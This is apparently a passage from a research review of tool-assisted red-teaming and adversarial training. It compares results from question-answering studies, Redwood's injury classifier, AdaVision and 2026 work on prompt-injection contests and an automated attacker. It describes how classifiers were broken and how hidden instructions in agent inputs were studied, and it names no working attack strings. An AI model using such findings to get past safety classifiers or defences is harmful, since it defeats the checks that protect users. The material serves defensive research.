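Frequent retraining is the most direct way to stop people repeating a tactic, because the tactic stops working. Where retraining is slow or expensive, as it is for a large chatbot, a team can get some of the same effect by closing a failure mode after, say, 20 confirmed breaks, which means telling everyone what the tactic was and no longer paying for examples of it. Somebody has to decide whether a new submission belongs to a closed failure mode, so the team should leave time for disputes.

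Suggestions should differ from person to person. The team can give each person a different section of the topic list, a different generator or a different set of starting examples, and swap them every few days. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) argues that a single general assistant may pull many writers towards similar ideas, while several assistants with different roles may offer a wider range, but it warns that extra assistants can distract people. A simpler option is to let people work with the AI in their native language. In the metaphor study, people who did this instead of working in English tended to produce more varied results, although the evidence was weak.

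Pay should favour new failure modes. If a familiar trick produces a break every 10 minutes and a new failure mode takes 40 minutes to find, a flat bonus pays four times as much per hour for repetition. To make exploring worthwhile, the bonus for the first break in a new group would have to be at least four times the ordinary one. Jo and Raghavan's trials give this approach some support. Among people who had the chatbot, those rewarded for originality wrote more varied texts than those rewarded for quality, and copied less of the chatbot's wording. The difference was clear for the pitches but not statistically significant for the stories, and the texts were still less varied than those of people writing alone. The two groups also had different instructions, so the reward may not explain the whole difference. Texts written for originality were of slightly lower technical quality, which for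 human adversaries might mean that validators reject more submissions.

Finally, a team should keep some people working without the tool, chosen at random and paid on the same terms. Any failure mode that only they find is a direct sign of what the tool is missing. The overlap between the groups also gives a rough estimate of how much both have missed:

estimated total = (failure modes found with the tool × failure modes found without it) / failure modes found by both

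If the assisted group finds 20 failure modes, the unaided group finds 12, and eight appear in both lists, the estimated total is 30. The two groups have found 24 together, so about six remain unfound. The true number is probably higher, because the formula assumes that all failure modes are equally easy to find, but both groups will tend to find the easy ones.

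## Testing whether the extra breaks improve the trained model

Teams that collect breaks for adversarial training want a model that fails less often afterwards. More breaks per hour, or more varied ones, don't guarantee this, because the model may learn little from them or learn something that helps only against people who use the same tool. To find out, a team has to train models on the data and compare them.

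### How to set up the comparison

The team trains three identical copies of a model, one on examples that people wrote with the tool, one on the same number that people wrote without it, and one on the same number of ordinary examples. The third copy is a control, because extra data of any kind may help. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) used an early version of this design, without a tool, in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*. They collected three rounds of 1,000 messages meant to get past a classifier of offensive language, and 3,000 messages from people who weren't trying to get past a classifier. After each round, they could compare models trained on equal amounts of each kind.

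Training on equal numbers of each kind of example shows which kind improves the model more per example. A team with a fixed budget should also compare the examples collected in equal hours of work, because a faster tool supplies more of them. It should repeat each training run several times with different random seeds, since two runs on the same small dataset can produce noticeably different models.

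Four measurements then cover different ways in which the training could succeed or fail:

- **Ordinary inputs** show whether the model has become worse at its normal job, for example by rejecting harmless text.
- **New examples of the same attack** show whether the model has learned more than the exact examples in its training set.
- **A different attack**, from people with another tool or none, shows whether the improvement extends beyond the first tool's style.
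- **Fresh human effort** shows how long people need to break the new model when they can adapt to it.

Testing a retrained model on stored attacks can't replace having people look for new ones, because people wrote the stored attacks to beat an older model. If the stored set contains ten tricks, retraining might defeat all ten but leave an eleventh that people find within an hour. The model would then get a perfect score on the stored set but be about as easy to break as before.

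### Training on assisted questions

Bartolo and colleagues came closest to running this comparison. They trained a separate copy of ELECTRA, a language model from 2020, on the 2,000 questions from each of their twenty settings, then measured each copy's F1 score (from 0 to 100) on several test sets. Three of these came from AdversarialQA, with questions people wrote to beat successively stronger models. The table shows the two hardest, along with the average over MRQA, a collection of 12 question-answering datasets. The assisted groups in the table had suggested answers and the generator trained on AdversarialQA.

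| How people wrote the training questions | Validated model error rate | Second-hardest test | Hardest test | MRQA average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drafts, no model to beat | 0.63% | 28.3 | 21.1 | 52.0 |
| No drafts, trying to beat the target | 1.86% | 34.2 | 26.9 | 58.8 |
| Likelihood drafts | 5.63% | 40.3 | 30.7 | 55.9 |
| Uncertainty drafts | 7.80% | 38.9 | 30.6 | 56.3 |
| Adversarial drafts | 9.46% | 36.2 | 30.3 | 55.2 |

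Adversarial selection produced the most breaks per hour, but likelihood selection produced better training data for the second-hardest test and equally good data for the hardest. A model trained on data from the setting with the highest error rate, 9.53 per cent, scored only 35.5 and 29.3 on these two tests. All the assisted datasets in the table beat the unassisted ones on the two adversarial tests, but did worse on MRQA than unassisted questions written to beat the target model.

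Bartolo and colleagues avoided most of the MRQA loss by adding 2,000 ordinary SQuAD questions to each training set. The model trained with likelihood drafts then averaged 59.7 on MRQA, against 60.1 for the model trained on unassisted adversarial data. The likelihood-draft model still scored highest on the hard tests, with 43.4 and 31.9, compared with 36.4 and 28.0 for adversarial drafts and 34.1 and 27.3 for unassisted data.

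The advantage of likelihood selection over adversarial selection is unlikely to be a chance result from one setting. In five pairs of settings, people tried to beat the target and only the choice between these two selection methods differed. The target's error rate was lower with likelihood selection in every pair. Yet the trained model scored higher with likelihood selection in six of the ten comparisons on the two hardest tests, and in nine of the ten after SQuAD questions were added.

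One reason may be that breaks were a small part of every training set. The likelihood dataset contained about 113 breaks and the adversarial one about 189. More than 90 per cent of each was questions the target had answered correctly, and these probably mattered more than the breaks. In one setting, people were given adversarial drafts but not told to beat a model. The error rate was 4.02 per cent, more than twice the rate for unassisted people trying to beat the target, but the resulting scores of 26.1 and 20.0 were lower than those from ordinary unassisted questions.

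Faulty questions could also explain the difference, since adversarial selection tends to show workers more of them. If a few pass validation, the new model learns incorrect answers. The selected questions may also be too similar to each other. Bartolo and colleagues did not test either explanation, and they report one score per dataset without showing how much it varies between training runs. The gap of 0.4 points on the hardest test could therefore be random variation. The gap of 4.1 on the other test is more believable because it grew to 7.0 with the SQuAD questions added.

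The assistant's training data had a large effect on the results. When people trying to beat the target used a generator trained only on SQuAD, models trained on the questions they wrote scored between 27.7 and 31.1 on the second-hardest test and about 24 on the hardest. Models trained on questions written without assistance scored higher, at 34.2 and 26.9. A team with no earlier attacks to train an assistant on could therefore get more breaks per hour but end up with worse training data. The generator trained on AdversarialQA had learned from questions collected in the same project as the test questions, so its drafts may have passed on the style of the test questions.

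Comparing equal numbers of questions also leaves out the time saved. The published times imply that writing 2,000 questions took about 50 hours without drafts and 31 hours with likelihood drafts and suggested answers. The assisted group therefore produced better data for the hardest tests in less time, and could have written more than 3,000 questions in the full 50 hours.

However, Bartolo and colleagues trained new models and did not retrain the target, the model that people were attacking. The target already scored 71.5 and 63.2 on the two hardest tests, far higher than any of the new models. Their results show how small datasets compare for training a new model, but not whether the breaks would have improved the target.

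### Whether adversarial data helps on other inputs

The mixed MRQA results fit a wider disagreement about whether training on adversarial data improves models, with or without tools. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned people to write questions either with a model to beat or without one, then trained models on equal amounts of each. Training on the adversarial questions improved performance on other adversarial tests but usually lowered it on 12 other datasets. But in the study by Bartolo and colleagues, when people wrote questions without assistance, trying to beat the target model raised the MRQA average from 52.0 to 58.8. Bartolo and colleagues suggest that adversarial data may help most when there is little training data.

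Kaushik and colleagues also found that a random sample of the questions people wrote while trying to beat the model often made better training data than the successful questions alone. A tool that saves only the successful questions could therefore discard useful data, so teams should also keep failed attempts whose answers validators have checked.

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, 2021) suspected that one round of collection was too short to show the benefit of adversarial data. They asked crowd workers to write sentences that did or did not follow from one of ten paragraphs, and ran 20 rounds with 550 sentences in each. One group had no model to beat, another faced the same model throughout, and a third faced a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Experts wrote a separate test set without trying to beat a model.

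Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds, then stopped helping much. By round 20, the model trained on attacks against the updated target was right on 84.4 per cent of the experts' examples and made 26 per cent fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. People were right 93.2 per cent of the time. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much, but Wallace and colleagues still considered them better value, because a smaller number of them helped more than a large number of ordinary ones.

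A short trial could therefore reject adversarial data that would have been worthwhile later. This contradicts the suggestion that such data helps most in small amounts, but the two studies used different tasks, so neither result can be assumed to hold for a new one. A team should compare training sets of several sizes and check whether the ranking changes. In the long study, the benefit also did not extend to two outside datasets with different source texts, where all the models performed about as well as the original one.

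### Redwood's retrained classifier

Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood measured all four kinds of improvement, but their experiment cannot show how much the tools contributed. They trained four classifiers on 166,210 passages each. The baseline had only ordinary story passages. For each later classifier, they replaced some of these with another kind of attack, first the hand-written ones, then the machine paraphrases and finally the tool-assisted rewrites. About 11 per cent of the last training set was adversarial. Since each set had more adversarial data than the one before, any improvement in the last step could come from the number of attacks rather than the tools. A fifth classifier, trained with 4,904 more hand-written attacks in place of the rewrites, would have separated these effects.

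The improvement was clearest against new attacks. Contractors took about twice as long to break the final classifier as the baseline, whether or not they had the tools. Without the tools, they took 2.2 times as long (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 3.5). This is encouraging because the classifier also became harder to break for people without the word menu, although it had trained on hand-written attacks too.

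Later classifiers also missed fewer of the attacks aimed at other versions. Part of this would happen even if the classifiers were equally good, since a passage that barely gets past one will often fail against another with different quirks. But attacks on the final classifier usually beat the earlier ones too.

The remaining failures also seemed less blatant in one researcher's blind ratings. The worst of the ten passages rated for the baseline was the one about the man with one hand. For the final classifier, the worst was one in which a woman who has just died meets her mother in the afterlife, and the continuation shows her father there too, implying that he has died.

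On ordinary text, the four classifiers missed two, three, two and two of the 2,447 injurious passages. Because the baseline missed only two, the test could hardly have shown an improvement. If misses occur at random, two misses are compatible with a true miss rate between about 1 in 10,000 and 3 in 1,000. To expect even 20 misses, Redwood would have needed about a million ordinary passages. Labeling each one twice, at its estimate of 33 cents a label, would have cost more than $600,000.

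The ordinary test was better at detecting whether adversarial training had harmed the classifier. All four classifiers wrongly rejected about a quarter of harmless passages, and the final one had the lowest rate, at 24.5 per cent. Ziegler and colleagues also compared them at looser thresholds, where each missed more injuries, and found that the adversarially trained versions were not noticeably worse. Adversarial training therefore doesn't seem to have damaged the classifier's normal performance.

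Members of the Redwood team later said that their first public account of the project had been too positive. They found that the classifier had barely learned to recognise the injuries in the attacks. With a cutoff of 0.5, it classified more than 99 per cent of the tool-assisted validation passages as safe, although labellers had marked 67 per cent of them as injurious. It therefore caught attacks in the main evaluation only because the cutoff there was very strict, at about 0.002. The team thought the model was too small to learn much from roughly 6,000 attacks written by people.

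A team member also needed only about 40 minutes to find the failure in which a man's eyes explode. Few of the contractors' attacks were this blatant, so the training set offered little protection against such cases. A classifier can become twice as hard for contractors to break and still be vulnerable to an attacker who looks for other kinds of failure.

The most serious doubt is whether the classifier gained any better understanding of injuries. Team members suspected that much of the measured gain came from recognising signs of an attack, such as the strained wording that word substitutions produce. Retraining more often might have forced contractors to make their attacks look like ordinary text.

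Someone could check this with the data and classifiers Redwood published. Labellers judged about 250 of the 1,584 test rewrites to contain no injury. If the final classifier flags these nearly as often as it flags rewrites that do contain injury and were aimed at the same earlier version, it is probably reacting to their style. The harmless rewrites are often borderline, which would make the result less clear. In a better test, contractors would use the word menu to edit plainly harmless passages, and researchers would count how many the classifier rejects.

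### Repairing an image classifier

Gao and colleagues used more safeguards when they tested whether failures found with AdaVision could improve a leading image classifier. They chose 30 groups of images on which it performed poorly, covering six categories, including bananas, brooms and lemons. They trained the classifier on 20 images from each group, 600 in all. For comparison, they trained another copy on 600 images from general searches for the six categories.

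| Test images | Before training | After general images | After AdaVision images |
|---|---|---|---|
| New images from the 30 groups | 72.6% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
| The same groups, from Google Images | 76.7% | 82.9% | 90.6% |
| 19 contrasting groups | 91.3% | 90.8% | 91.9% |
| ImageNet, the standard test | 88.4% | 88.5% | 88.4% |
| The six categories in five other datasets | 78.0% | 82.1% | 84.0% |

Accuracy rose from 72.6 to 91.2 per cent, but general images alone raised it to 82.5 per cent. AdaVision's images added the other 8.7 points, slightly less than half of the gain. On the five other datasets, they added only 1.9 of the 6.0 points gained. Without the comparison group, all of this improvement would have seemed to come from finding failures.

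The classifier often mistook lemons beside a cup of tea for consommé, a clear soup. It could have learned to avoid this mistake by never answering "consommé", so Gao and colleagues also tested it on a contrasting group, pictures of consommé. Accuracy on the contrasting groups did not fall. The researchers also tested it on the Google images because the training images and the main test images came from the same collection and could have shared features unrelated to the failures.

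These results are good evidence that training on a modest number of well-chosen failures can repair specific weaknesses without harming the rest of the model. But the experiment covered only six categories and one round of training, and nobody attacked the repaired classifier again. It also included no images that people found without a tool, so it doesn't show whether failures found with a tool make better training data.

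### Current language models

A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that trained a current language model on tool-assisted human attacks and compared the result with training on unassisted ones. Deng and colleagues, for example, measured the success and variety of attacks but did not retrain the target model. Developers do have human attacks to train on. For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), Dziemian, Lin and colleagues ran a public contest in which people hid instructions in material that AI agents would read. The researchers gave each participating developer all the attacks on its models to help make those models more robust.

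The most detailed recent results come from attacks written by a model. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe an automated attacker that OpenAI used to train GPT-5.6 to resist hidden instructions. They argue that collections of attacks from people, prompted models and real incidents are too small, so a model trained on them soon learns their particular patterns and remains vulnerable to attackers who adapt. The Redwood team had a similar worry about its own classifier.

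A controlled experiment at OpenAI supports training against an attacker that keeps changing. The researchers trained a smaller model against three kinds of attacker. The first was fixed, the second was fixed but could test its attacks on the model before submitting them, and the third kept learning as the model improved. The model trained against the third attacker improved fastest and became the most robust on tests it had not trained on. Human adversaries can adapt in the same way if a team retrains the target often enough.

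OpenAI also took unusual care to separate its training and test attacks. It trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It excluded from training some datasets and every task in which an agent writes software. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50 and 89 per cent of the attacks in these tests. When GPT-Red made new attacks in scenarios from the public contest, fewer than 4 per cent succeeded, a lower rate than for earlier models. But GPT-5.6 differs from those models in many other ways, so the attack data may not explain the whole improvement. GPT-Red also wrote the training attacks, so GPT-5.6 may have learned patterns specific to them.

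Human attacks from the contest test that last possibility. GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, including one that the automatic grader marked as successful until a person corrected the result. This suggests that training on attacks written by a model can also protect against attacks written by people. But the contestants wrote their attacks in 2025 against earlier models, and OpenAI does not report how long people would need to break GPT-5.6 if they could adapt to its replies.
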